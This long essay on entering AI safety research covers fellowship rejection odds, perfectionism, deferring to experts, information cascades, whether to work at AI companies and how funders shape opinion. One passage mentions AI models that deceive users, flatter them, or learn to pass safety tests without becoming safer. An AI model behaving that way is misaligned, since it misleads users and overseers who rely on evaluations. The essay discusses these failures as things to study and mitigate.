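Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 200 of the applicants would do good work if admitted. Even a programme that never made a mistake would reject 150 of those 200. If it chose imperfectly, and only 30 of the places went to people who would do good work, it would reject 170 people who would do good work and 780 who wouldn't.

An applicant who knew nothing else about herself would start with a 20% chance of belonging to the capable group. After a rejection, her chance is 170 out of 950, or about 18%. In general, it is

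(g − aq) / (1 − a)

where g is the share of applicants who are capable, a is the acceptance rate, and q is the share of admitted people who are capable. With perfect selection, q is 1 and a rejection lowers her chance from 20% to 16%. An offer tells her much more, since in the imperfect programme it raises her chance from 20% to 60%.

This depends on there being many more capable applicants than places. If only 50 of the 1,000 could do the work and the programme found them all, a rejection would show that an applicant couldn't. Kidd's remark that proficient people are turned away suggests that there are many capable applicants. But *Talent Constraints* reports that many fellowships don't fill all their places, so they must be rejecting some people for reasons other than lack of room.

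A long run of rejections is stronger evidence. Ten independent rejections would lower the applicant's chance from 20% to about 6%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because fellowships look for similar things, and one gap in her CV could explain all ten. If so, the rejections would be a reason to fill that gap.

The stage at which she was rejected matters too. The first screen at MATS removes only the 10% of applicants who clearly fall short of a minimum, so failing it is informative. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list had got further than 91% of applicants, yet any of them who received no offer might feel just as rejected as someone who failed the first screen.

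Programmes also find it hard to predict who will do well. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. The samples were small (55 to 67 people) and included only admitted fellows. Applications would probably predict more across all applicants, because the weakest never got a rating. MATS concludes that it can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that precise ranking among the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

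The use of a standard coding test in selection looks especially doubtful. Scores predicted who got in, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, and MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in American programmes that train physician-scientists. Nothing they measured about applicants predicted how people did once admitted, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

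About a quarter of MATS applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had presumably improved or learned how to write the application. Others may have come close the first time, while people with little chance may not have reapplied. An applicant can't conclude from these figures that reapplying would double her odds, but an earlier rejection doesn't rule her out.

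Someone with a 5% chance of an offer from each application would need to make 14 independent applications to be more likely than not to receive one. At 20 hours each, these would take seven working weeks. Pivotal, another fellowship, has cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, partly because it saw how much of applicants' time the process was taking.

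A commenter on Arb Research's assessment thought that rejection mostly hurts people who are very unsure of themselves and feel they need permission to begin. A confident applicant starts a project anyway. Ezra, who took so long to apply, is likely to read a rejection letter as proof that he was right to hesitate, though given the arithmetic above it should hardly change his mind.

### Competing with AI

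Newcomers can now compare themselves with machines as well as with famous researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

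This weakens the case for a common kind of beginner's project, in which a fellow takes a known failure, tries several fixes and reports which works best. Skill at such projects is a poor basis for a career. The fellow also has less reason to spend six months polishing the result, since AI agents may have produced a better one by the time she shares it.

It helped the agents that someone had already described each failure and found a way to measure it. Their success is much weaker evidence that they can solve problems nobody can yet measure, decide which failures matter, or notice when a model has learned to pass the test without becoming safer. It also doesn't show that beginners in particular are obsolete, because the people whose ideas did worse were experienced. On well-defined tasks, a beginner who can direct agents and check their work may now be closer to an expert than she would have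 been two years ago.

*Talent Constraints* predicts that employers' need for junior researchers will keep falling as AI shifts demand towards people who can work independently and supervise others. Newcomers have traditionally developed the judgement this requires partly by running routine experiments, and it isn't clear how they will develop it if AI agents run them instead. A fellow could reasonably choose a project in which the hard part is working out what to measure, and use agents for the rest, though nobody knows whether this will be enough to get her hired in 2028.

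The worry can also become a reason to do nothing. Ivanov describes Alex, an engineer at a company working against ageing, who quits because he thinks advanced AI will either destroy humanity or stop ageing by itself. Alex then wonders whether he should bother to floss his teeth. A newcomer could similarly argue that AI will soon do all the safety research. But she doesn't know when that will happen, and work done before then may affect how safely it happens.

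### What treatment can change

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a well-tested treatment for perfectionism. A client learns how her rules keep the problem going. If she misses a standard, she criticises herself, and if she meets it, she decides it was too easy and raises it. The client then tests these rules in practice. For example, a fellow might write down what she expects her mentor to think of a draft with two unfinished sections, send it, and compare his reply with her prediction.

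*The efficacy of randomised controlled trials of cognitive behaviour therapy for perfectionism* (Galloway, Watson and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 trials with 912 participants. Treatment reduced perfectionism by a medium to large amount. It also reduced anxiety by about 0.4 standard deviations and depression by about 0.6, which means the average treated person was less depressed than about 73% of the comparison group. Many comparison groups were on waiting lists, which tends to make a treatment look more effective, and none of the trials recruited AI safety researchers. The evidence is still much stronger than it is for most advice in the field.

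There is no comparable body of trials for impostor feelings, and Bravata and colleagues found no published study of a treatment for them. CBT for perfectionism may help, since both problems involve fear of making mistakes and being found out, but this is a guess.

Rodriguez and Long give some reason for modest expectations. Rodriguez once thought that the right tools would let her feel less like an impostor, but has come to accept that she can change less about herself than she had hoped. In 2019 she felt so much like an impostor that she couldn't type anything for a report on the collapse of civilisation. She got through it with months of daily calls with Long and a set of goals she had staked money on, which cost her hundreds of dollars. Long found CBT useful but noticed that he sometimes used it to bully the part of himself that didn't want to do a task. He had also sometimes tried new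 note-taking apps and timers when the real problem was that he didn't care about the project.

A friend once asked him what researchers in general need, and he immediately listed deadlines, people who check on them, regular feedback and some breaks. Until then he had blamed himself for needing the same things. Salaried researchers usually get these from a manager, while someone living on an individual grant has to arrange them.

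Treatment can change how a person responds to real job insecurity, but not how many posts there are. Therapy might have helped Ezra apply a year earlier and take the rejections less personally, but he would still have had rent to pay. A therapist who told him that his fears about the job market were irrational would be wrong and would probably lose his trust. Bella, another of Ivanov's cases, became more anxious when her therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. A therapist could more usefully help Ezra separate "very few people get these jobs", which is true, from "I am not good enough to try", which he has hardly tested.

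Programmes could cheaply remove some of the uncertainty. *Talent Constraints* suggests telling applicants when they met the bar and were rejected only for lack of places, and letting people who nearly got into one fellowship skip the first round at another. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities and ways to improve. MATS has considered identifying fellows at risk of unemployment early and helping them make backup plans. These measures would make rejection more informative and less frightening, but only longer contracts and more permanent posts would reduce the insecurity.

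Until those exist, an applicant can limit how much she risks on the outcome. She might decide in advance how many rounds to enter and how much of her savings to spend, keep her current job while she applies, and finish one small piece of work she can show people whether or not she is accepted.

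## When to rely on other people's judgement

A newcomer choosing a research subject can ask a researcher she admires what matters most, or read the arguments and decide for herself. When Nanda entered the field, people told him he needed to form an inside view, which he took to mean that he had to settle, alone and before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help. It also seemed low-status to him to work on something just because smart people endorsed it. The stress almost made him give up. He later guessed, without much confidence, that about 40% of people who try to form inside views do so in an unhealthy way.

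### The case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by Greg Lewis, the biosecurity specialist Nanda defers to, makes the most thorough case for relying on other people's judgement. Lewis argues that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally capable person.

He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have heard all of each other's reasons, and Adam still thinks it 80% likely that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice says 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Over thousands of such trees, he would make smaller errors this way than by leaning towards one of the two. Adam has no better reason than Oliver does to favour Adam's estimate. He may feel that his point about the shape of the leaves deserves extra weight, but his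 80% already includes it, so giving it extra weight would count it twice.

Larger groups do better still. If people's errors are independent, averaging n guesses divides the typical error by the square root of n, so ten guesses cut it by about two thirds. Lewis compares one's own brain to a sundial and the brains of people who know far more to an atomic clock, and the sundial adds nothing for anyone who can read the clock.

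Lewis then goes through the usual excuses for ignoring experts. After an introductory economics course, a student may think she can prove that a minimum wage reduces employment, yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided. They all know her proof, so they presumably know something else too. People who dismiss experts as biased have to show that they are less biased themselves, and that the experts' greater knowledge doesn't make up for the bias. Someone with a new argument can publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. Mavericks are sometimes right, but Lewis thinks they are wrong more often. He compares even the admired ones to venture capitalists, who do better than chance although most of their bets fail.

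The hard part of deferring to experts is deciding who they are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists were building one. An outsider had to know something about the subject to pick the right group, but people defer so that they don't need that knowledge. Lewis concedes that his method works less well in such cases.

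Averaging people's guesses also reduces error less when their errors are correlated, as they may be among AI safety researchers, many of whom have read the same essays. If ten people's errors are independent, the average of their guesses has 32% of one person's typical error. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and consulting another 990 people lowers it only to 71%.

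### The case for judging for oneself

Yudkowsky published the best-known reply the same year, in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he argues that how far to trust an institution depends on its incentives, which an outsider can often examine. An investor who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, so amateurs rarely beat the market. Fixing many of the faults in medicine or central banking brings no such reward.

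He therefore expects competence to vary a great deal, even within one profession. He once panicked in an emergency room because his girlfriend was seeing lopsided blobs of colour, which he took for a sign of brain damage. The staff were unconcerned, and she turned out to have a migraine. A dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, which he got rid of eight years later with an antifungal shampoo he found by searching online. He concluded that he should trust neither his doctor nor himself without checking.

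Yudkowsky thinks modest people turn a question about evidence into one about rank. They ask whether they are smarter than their doctor, decide they aren't, and stop there. He would rather they ask how well medicine handles the particular problem, and then notice how their own attempts turn out.

He also thinks modesty discards useful evidence. Suppose a person judges her reliability only by how often people who believe they reason well are right. By the same logic, she should think there is a one in three chance that she is asleep, since people sleep for about a third of their lives and dreamers usually believe they are awake. She can judge much better by looking at the details of her situation. This argument works against crude versions of modesty, but Lewis weights people's opinions by their knowledge and track records. When Yudkowsky asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in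 God, as most people do, the answer was "Just no". Lewis gives a better answer. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because most believers did not reach their belief independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists, though some very thoughtful people believe.

Yudkowsky recommends less independence than his reputation suggests. He thinks finding the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than contributing something original, just as picking the winner of a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He estimates that a person might improve on civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of effort. About once a year, they might combine other people's unpopular but correct ideas into something that works better for them than the standard advice. They can pick a side among experts much more often. When Yudkowsky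 decided that the Bank of Japan was making a mistake, he was siding with economists such as Scott Sumner rather than relying on a theory of his own. He also recommends betting. After losing $25 on a bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, he trusted them more.

One reader of the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, took it to mean that general maxims about trusting experts do harm and that people should judge case by case. The reader agreed but found this fairly obvious.

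Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky would expect a student to overturn the field's thinking in her first year. They disagree about whether she may side with a minority of experts because she finds their arguments better. Lewis thinks the student's opinion barely changes the balance of expert opinion. Yudkowsky thinks she can often be right if she follows the arguments and looks for signs of who has been reliable.

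Nanda suggests asking whether the people one trusts would find out if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. In AI safety, experts have no reliable way to check their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. But a newcomer can't check her own estimate either, so this is no reason for her to trust herself more. On a narrower question, such as whether a technique for reading a model's internal workings gives reliable results, researchers can run experiments, and those who have run them deserve much more deference.

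### Truth, choice of work, research skill and motivation

A newcomer has to decide what is true, what to work on, how to do the work well and how to stay motivated. The best policy on deferring to others may differ for each, and much of the confusion about deference comes from treating them as one decision.

Lewis's argument is most convincing for questions about what is true. Nanda says it isn't hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and that he can average the views of several of them. He tries to form his own views but defers a lot on big decisions, because he expects that to be more accurate.

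To do research well, a researcher needs her own understanding of why the work might help. She makes dozens of small choices a week about which odd result to follow up and which experiment to drop. If she knows only that an expert considers her topic important, she has little to guide those choices. She needs this understanding only in her own area. Someone who studies the internals of neural networks can defer to others on AI timelines without doing worse research. Nanda built up this understanding at Anthropic by asking his mentor, Chris Olah, for advice and gradually absorbing how Olah thought.

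Nanda finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and he ranks motivation above accuracy among his reasons for forming views. Someone else may happily run operations for a team whose judgement she trusts, and Nanda thinks she shouldn't feel guilty about it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested a reasonable standard for people in policy, operations and community building, which is to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to questions that are new to them.

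These needs can conflict. A researcher may need to believe in her project to work hard on it, even when experts on the whole think it will probably fail. Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues for his own economic theory in his research but says that if he were dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis suspects that many people can't keep up this split between what they argue for and what they would act on, and that groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident.

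### Ten researchers who disagree

Nanda gives the example of a newcomer choosing what to work on when ten good AI safety researchers all believe different things and she has no idea who is right. Her all-things-considered view should give each of them a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks she will achieve more by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on that agenda than by dividing her effort among all ten.

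Working on one agenda has an advantage because each agenda takes time to learn. If a researcher could be useful from the first day, dividing her time would make no difference on average. Over two years she would spend an expected 2.4 months on the correct agenda, whether she gave all 24 months to one agenda with a 10% chance of being right or 2.4 months to each of the ten. Suppose instead that each agenda takes six months to learn. With one agenda she has 18 useful months and a 10% chance that the agenda is correct, which makes 1.8 expected months. If she splits her time equally between two agendas, the figure falls to 1.2, and with four or more she spends all her time learning.

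She can therefore work as though one researcher is right while believing that he probably isn't. But after two years among his colleagues, she may forget that she picked him at random and tell the next newcomer how confident she is in him, as if she had compared all ten.

The example also shows why a field may benefit when its newcomers spread out. If ten of them each choose at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that nobody works on the correct agenda. If they all follow the most famous researcher, who is no more likely to be right than the others, the chance is 90%.

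### Working on an expert's topic without understanding it

Shah argues that the usual debate about deference is mostly irrelevant to research, since the aim of research is to discover something new, not just to hold correct opinions. In his example, Bob is new to AI safety and asks Alice, an expert, what would be most valuable to work on. She says "robustness", meaning roughly that neural networks should behave reliably in unfamiliar situations. Her answer leaves out her detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which kinds of robustness would help, so Bob will probably make networks robust in some way that doesn't matter.

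Shah gives Bob a 1% chance of making valuable progress on Alice's topic. On impact regularisation, which means penalising an AI system for side effects and which Bob has thought through for himself, he gives him 50%. Bob should choose Alice's topic only if

value of Alice's topic / value of Bob's topic > Bob's chance on his own topic / Bob's chance on hers

The right-hand side is 50% divided by 1%, so progress on Alice's topic would have to be 50 times as valuable as progress on Bob's. Shah considers that unlikely. Bob should still bet on Alice if someone asks him which of them has ranked the two topics correctly.

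Shah added that Bob could work on Alice's agenda if she were available to mentor him, and that this would probably do more good. If her help raised his chance of success from 1% to 25%, her topic would need to be only twice as valuable as his own.

Even that can be a close decision. Say Bob thinks it 80% likely that Alice has ranked the two topics correctly, and that the better topic is worth three times as much as the other. Her topic is then worth 2.6 units on average (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) and his is worth 1.4. Multiplying by his chances of success, 25% on her topic and 50% on his, gives 0.65 for hers and 0.70 for his. His own topic comes out slightly ahead, even though he thinks Alice is four times as likely to be right. But this calculation leaves out what he would learn from her, which could easily make her topic the better choice.

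These percentages are illustrative, and 50% seems too high for a beginner. If Bob's real chance on his own topic is 5%, he should prefer the mentored project even if its subject is worth only a quarter as much. A newcomer who can get a good mentor should usually take the mentor's topic and learn the reasons for it while working on it. A newcomer who has only a senior researcher's list of important problems should be much more wary of picking the top item.

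### How agreement stops being evidence

A hundred people who agree may have very little evidence between them if most of them are copying, so following a whole community may be less safe than it feels to a newcomer. Nanda describes how this starts. He works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about relying on Alice alone, but he joins them because he sees that two people now believe in it. Charlie then sees three believers, which looks like even stronger support.

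In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of this process, which they called an information cascade. Suppose one of two research agendas is better, and nobody knows which. People choose in turn, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Each person also has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

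The first person follows her impression. The second person makes the same choice if his impression matches it, and flips a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both choose agenda A. The third person's impression is that B is better, but she knows that the first person favoured A and that the second probably did too, so she sensibly chooses A. The fourth person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A whatever her impression was. He is therefore in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

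After two people have chosen, there is a 59.5% chance that a herd has formed around the better agenda, a 19.5% chance that it has formed around the worse one, and a 21% chance that the two choices cancel out and the process starts again. The herd that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. If eleven people instead wrote down their impressions without seeing one another's and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

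| What a newcomer knows | Chance that the favoured agenda is better |
|---|---|
| One person's independent impression | 70% |
| A herd of any size | 75% |
| Two independent impressions that agree | 84% |
| The majority of eleven independent impressions | 92% |

Agreement between two people who thought separately is better evidence than agreement among a thousand who copied one another. Copying is reasonable for each person, since it makes her right 75% of the time instead of 70%, but it means others don't learn what she would have concluded on her own.

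People can fix this by stating their own impression separately from their all-things-considered view. The third person could say, "I'm choosing A, but my own impression was that B is better." She still makes the more accurate choice, and the fourth person can count three impressions instead of having to interpret two choices.

Lewis reaches the same conclusion from a smaller example. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice defers to Adam by moving to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own impression is 0.4, then averages their numbers with his own and gets 0.6. With Beatrice's original number, he would have got 0.53. Her revised number already included half of Adam's opinion, so Charlie counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis thinks one's own impression is usually more helpful to share publicly, and that the all-things-considered view is mostly for private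 use.

Real people also exchange reasons, so AI safety is less prone to cascades than the model is. Cascades are fragile too, because a herd that rests on two people's impressions can reverse when someone publishes one strong piece of evidence. The remedy is imperfect, since two people who formed their impressions from the same essay are not independent, even if they report them honestly. Sharing an unpopular impression with people who award grants and jobs also takes some courage.

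### Whether a field needs disagreement

If everyone followed Lewis's advice and did nothing else, nobody would discover anything. Lewis admits this, and wants some people to pursue ideas they think are probably wrong, because one of those ideas may succeed. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer models to study how much disagreement a scientific community needs.

In his models, scientists choose between an established treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her beliefs. Suppose the new treatment is better but does badly in a few early trials. If everyone sees those results at once, they may all give it up and, without further trials, never learn that it was better.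 In a group with fewer connections, some scientists haven't seen those results and keep testing. Such groups took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman illustrates this with stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and they were right. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing for longer. But when he combined the two, the scientists could stay divided for far too long.

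Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later tested how widely the result holds, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that fewer connections help only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few scientists, each trial is small and the two options are nearly equal. On easier problems, well-connected groups were faster and just as reliable.

AI safety looks more like the hard case, because it has few researchers and its results are often ambiguous. That gives some support for newcomers pursuing an unfashionable agenda, and for funders paying for several. But scientists in the model always learn whether a patient recovered, whereas safety researchers rarely get such clear feedback. Waiting in the model also uses up nothing but time, which people with short timelines think they lack. The model gives a reason to keep several agendas going, but it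 can't be used to work out how many, or whether a particular neglected idea deserves another year.

### Whether to work at an AI company

Sometimes experts split over a decision that a newcomer can't avoid. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the danger surged. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave too. He told them that their efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that for years he had played down the risks himself, believing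 whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

Equally well-informed people have gone the other way. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Bengio grants that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. Less flatteringly, Coxon said that many colleagues had accepted the race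 as inevitable and were just trying to make their own part of it safe.

A newcomer deciding whether to work at an AI company can't settle the question by asking who takes the danger more seriously. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. They agree with him about the risk but not about what one person should do. Lewis's rule for divided experts is to have little confidence in either answer. The rule is sound, but it doesn't tell her whether to accept a job, and she has to either take it or decline.

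Yudkowsky would have her look at the incentives on both sides. People who stay keep high salaries and interesting work, and would find it painful to conclude that they were doing harm. Those who have left gave up that pay and work, and it would hurt them to think they did so for nothing. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and he writes in his letter that it needs people like his readers. These incentives are a reason to give less weight to how sure people sound, though they don't make anyone wrong.

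Nanda's argument for picking one expert and committing doesn't carry over well either. A newcomer who picks the wrong research agenda wastes two years, but if Bengio is right, joining a company may make things worse, because she may help it build more powerful models or look more responsible than it is. When one side thinks an option is harmful rather than just useless, she has more reason to look for work that both sides would welcome, such as, probably, evaluating models at METR or a government institute. Such jobs are scarce, though, and someone whose only offer comes from a company still has to decide whether to take it.

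She can make that decision easier by asking about the particular job. A job testing models for dangerous behaviour, with the freedom to publish bad results, is more likely to be a good choice than one with "safety" in the title that mainly involves making a model easier for customers to use. She can ask former members of the team whether their findings ever delayed a release. She is also in a different position from the people Bengio was addressing. A senior researcher who resigns publicly may draw attention to the danger, as Coxon did, but hardly anyone will notice that a graduate has turned down an offer.

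### When most AI researchers worry about something else

The broadest disagreement is with AI researchers outside the field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most people in AI safety worry more about other risks. About 68% of those surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

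A newcomer who wants to defer must decide which group knows more. AI researchers in general understand how the systems work, but many have spent little time on whether people could lose control of them. AI safety researchers have thought most about that question, but they entered the field partly because they were already convinced of the danger. Lewis describes the same problem with philosophers of religion. They know the arguments about God best, and most of them believe in God, but believers are more likely to choose the subject.

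Selection of this kind can produce near-unanimity. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the arguments about AI risk and 200 find them convincing. If half of the convinced and 2% of the others go on to work in AI safety, the field gains 100 believers and 16 sceptics. A newcomer would find that 86% of her colleagues were convinced, though 80% of those who studied the arguments were not. The numbers are invented, and the 200 could still be right, but the example shows why agreement inside the field is weak evidence and why a newcomer should read some capable critics directly, not only her colleagues' summaries of them.

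The two groups are also closer than their lists of worries suggest, since a person can worry most about false information and still take extinction seriously. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They answered in 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so their opinions may well have changed.

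Someone who defers to the wider community can therefore still reasonably choose a career in AI safety, because a 5% or 10% chance of extinction is ample reason for a few thousand people to work on preventing it. But some sacrifices would be harder to justify. A student considering leaving her degree a year early because everyone in her reading group expects catastrophe by 2029 could first ask whether she would still leave if she gave equal weight to the views of researchers outside the group.

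## How programmes, funders and friendships shape opinion

The student in that reading group would find it hard to give outsiders equal weight because she seldom meets any. Her opinions depend partly on who admits her to programmes, supervises her, pays her and lives with her, and these influences start long before she asks whose judgement to trust.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* begins with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company. She eventually realises that a single community has informed her major life decisions. The paper examines four activities that hold this community together: forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. People also learn a great deal from all four, so it is hard to tell learning from conformity.

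### Who gets in

MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to rank the risks from AI, to find out whether they were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. In an internal analysis, MATS called the score a cheap, effective screen and recommended keeping it, but not trusting it blindly. It also found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind of reference. MATS says that once fellows arrive, mentors rate them on "mission alignment" as well as skill.

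A programme that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has good reason to select applicants by how they rank their priorities, since it doesn't want to train people who will go on to build more powerful models. But selectors can't tell from a ranking whether an applicant doesn't care or has thought hard and reached a different order. Applicants who guess the expected answer also gain an advantage.

MATS screens its mentors too. For the winter of 2024–25, it had 87 applications from would-be mentors and asked 12 experienced people to rate them. The successful mentors then chose fellows, who often chose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", and it makes sense for staff who can't judge every branch of research themselves. It also means an unusual idea usually needs an established person's approval before any newcomer can work on it. MATS tried to broaden the mix by taking some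 mentors with middling ratings. A commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check a chain of anonymous advisers, and MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Nanda and Hobbhahn.

Fellows who agree with one another may have agreed before they arrived. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* raises the same problem about careers. In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Without comparison groups, nobody knows how much a programme changes people's careers or opinions.

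### Twelve weeks, one mentor and a paper

In 2026 someone who had talked one-to-one with about 75 fellows from five programmes wrote that fellows usually absorb the prevailing mood, pick a project, carry it out and produce a paper or report. The writer believed a large share of fellows couldn't explain from scratch how AI might cause a catastrophe or predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question.

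This is one person's impression, drawn mostly from people in AI governance, and nobody tested the fellows. The writer also admitted to fitting the description, and so may overestimate how common the problem is. The suggested causes are more convincing than that estimate, because anyone can check them against how programmes run. Programmes last eight to twelve weeks, which is barely enough to get a project going. Most mentors have an agenda, and a fellow who spends three weeks questioning it looks like a bad fellow. A finished paper also helps her get a job more than a better understanding of why the problem is hard, which is difficult to show an employer.

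Most people on a competitive programme about the dangers of AI would also be embarrassed to admit that they don't know why AI is dangerous. Suppose 20 of 30 fellows can't explain the main argument, but only two say so. Everyone assumes that the rest understand, which gives the other 18 another reason to keep quiet.

The pressure to produce something starts before the fellowship. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as practically a requirement for getting into MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows working with one large group of mentors often get funding to finish their projects, which usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. These fellows hear pitches from mentors but can also pitch their own ideas, so some have more freedom than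 the usual description of a fellowship implies.

University supervisors can also narrow a student's choices. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. Several interviewees had supervisors or institutions that discouraged such research or saw no value in it. One PhD student, whose adviser mainly wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. In the survey, though, researchers rated career damage as a minor obstacle (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4) and lack of time as a much bigger one (2.6). Supervisors' disapproval seems to matter a lot, but only to a few people.

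The best reply to these concerns is that people find out what they think by doing research. The writer who talked to the fellows accepts that many researchers developed their best intuitions this way, and that a programme with 30 deeply confused people and no papers would be worse. Nanda's account of learning from Olah at Anthropic also supports the reply. A fellow who works on someone else's project for twelve weeks loses little if she returns to the larger questions afterwards, but she may not return to them, because her next fellowship or job will have deadlines too.

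### Where the money comes from

A funder can influence opinion without telling anyone what to believe. Transformer reports that donors close to effective altruism fund much of the field's research and training. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area typically have close friends, colleagues or partners at other organisations in the field. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these overlaps in good faith. But a junior researcher whose grant, reference and next job depend on people who know one another can work out which opinions those people will welcome.

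Concentration also makes funders' mistakes harder to escape. If five funders each have an 80% chance of rejecting a good but unfamiliar idea and decide independently, there is a 33% chance that all five reject it. If four of them follow the fifth, the chance is 80%. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes a possible example of shared judgement. It claims that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations, and mentions an influential 2022 memo that warned against "mass movement building" because it might dilute the field's quality.

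Research topics can become fashionable for similar reasons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network is doing internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and a co-author gave a lighthearted explanation of its appeal to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

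MATS reported that 52% of its presentations in the winter of 2023–24 featured interpretability. It then announced that it would move away from such heavy dominance by one subject, and a year later it placed 18 of 77 fellows (23%) with interpretability mentors. A share of presentations isn't quite the same as a share of fellows, but the fall is large. The organisers corrected an imbalance, but they could have changed what dozens of newcomers worked on just as quickly if they had been mistaken.

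People who work at AI companies often face pressure to be optimistic about AI. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for claims about how good AI would be was "much, much lower" than for claims about its downsides. A newcomer who moves from a non-profit to a company may therefore face different pressures.

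### How far the field keeps to itself

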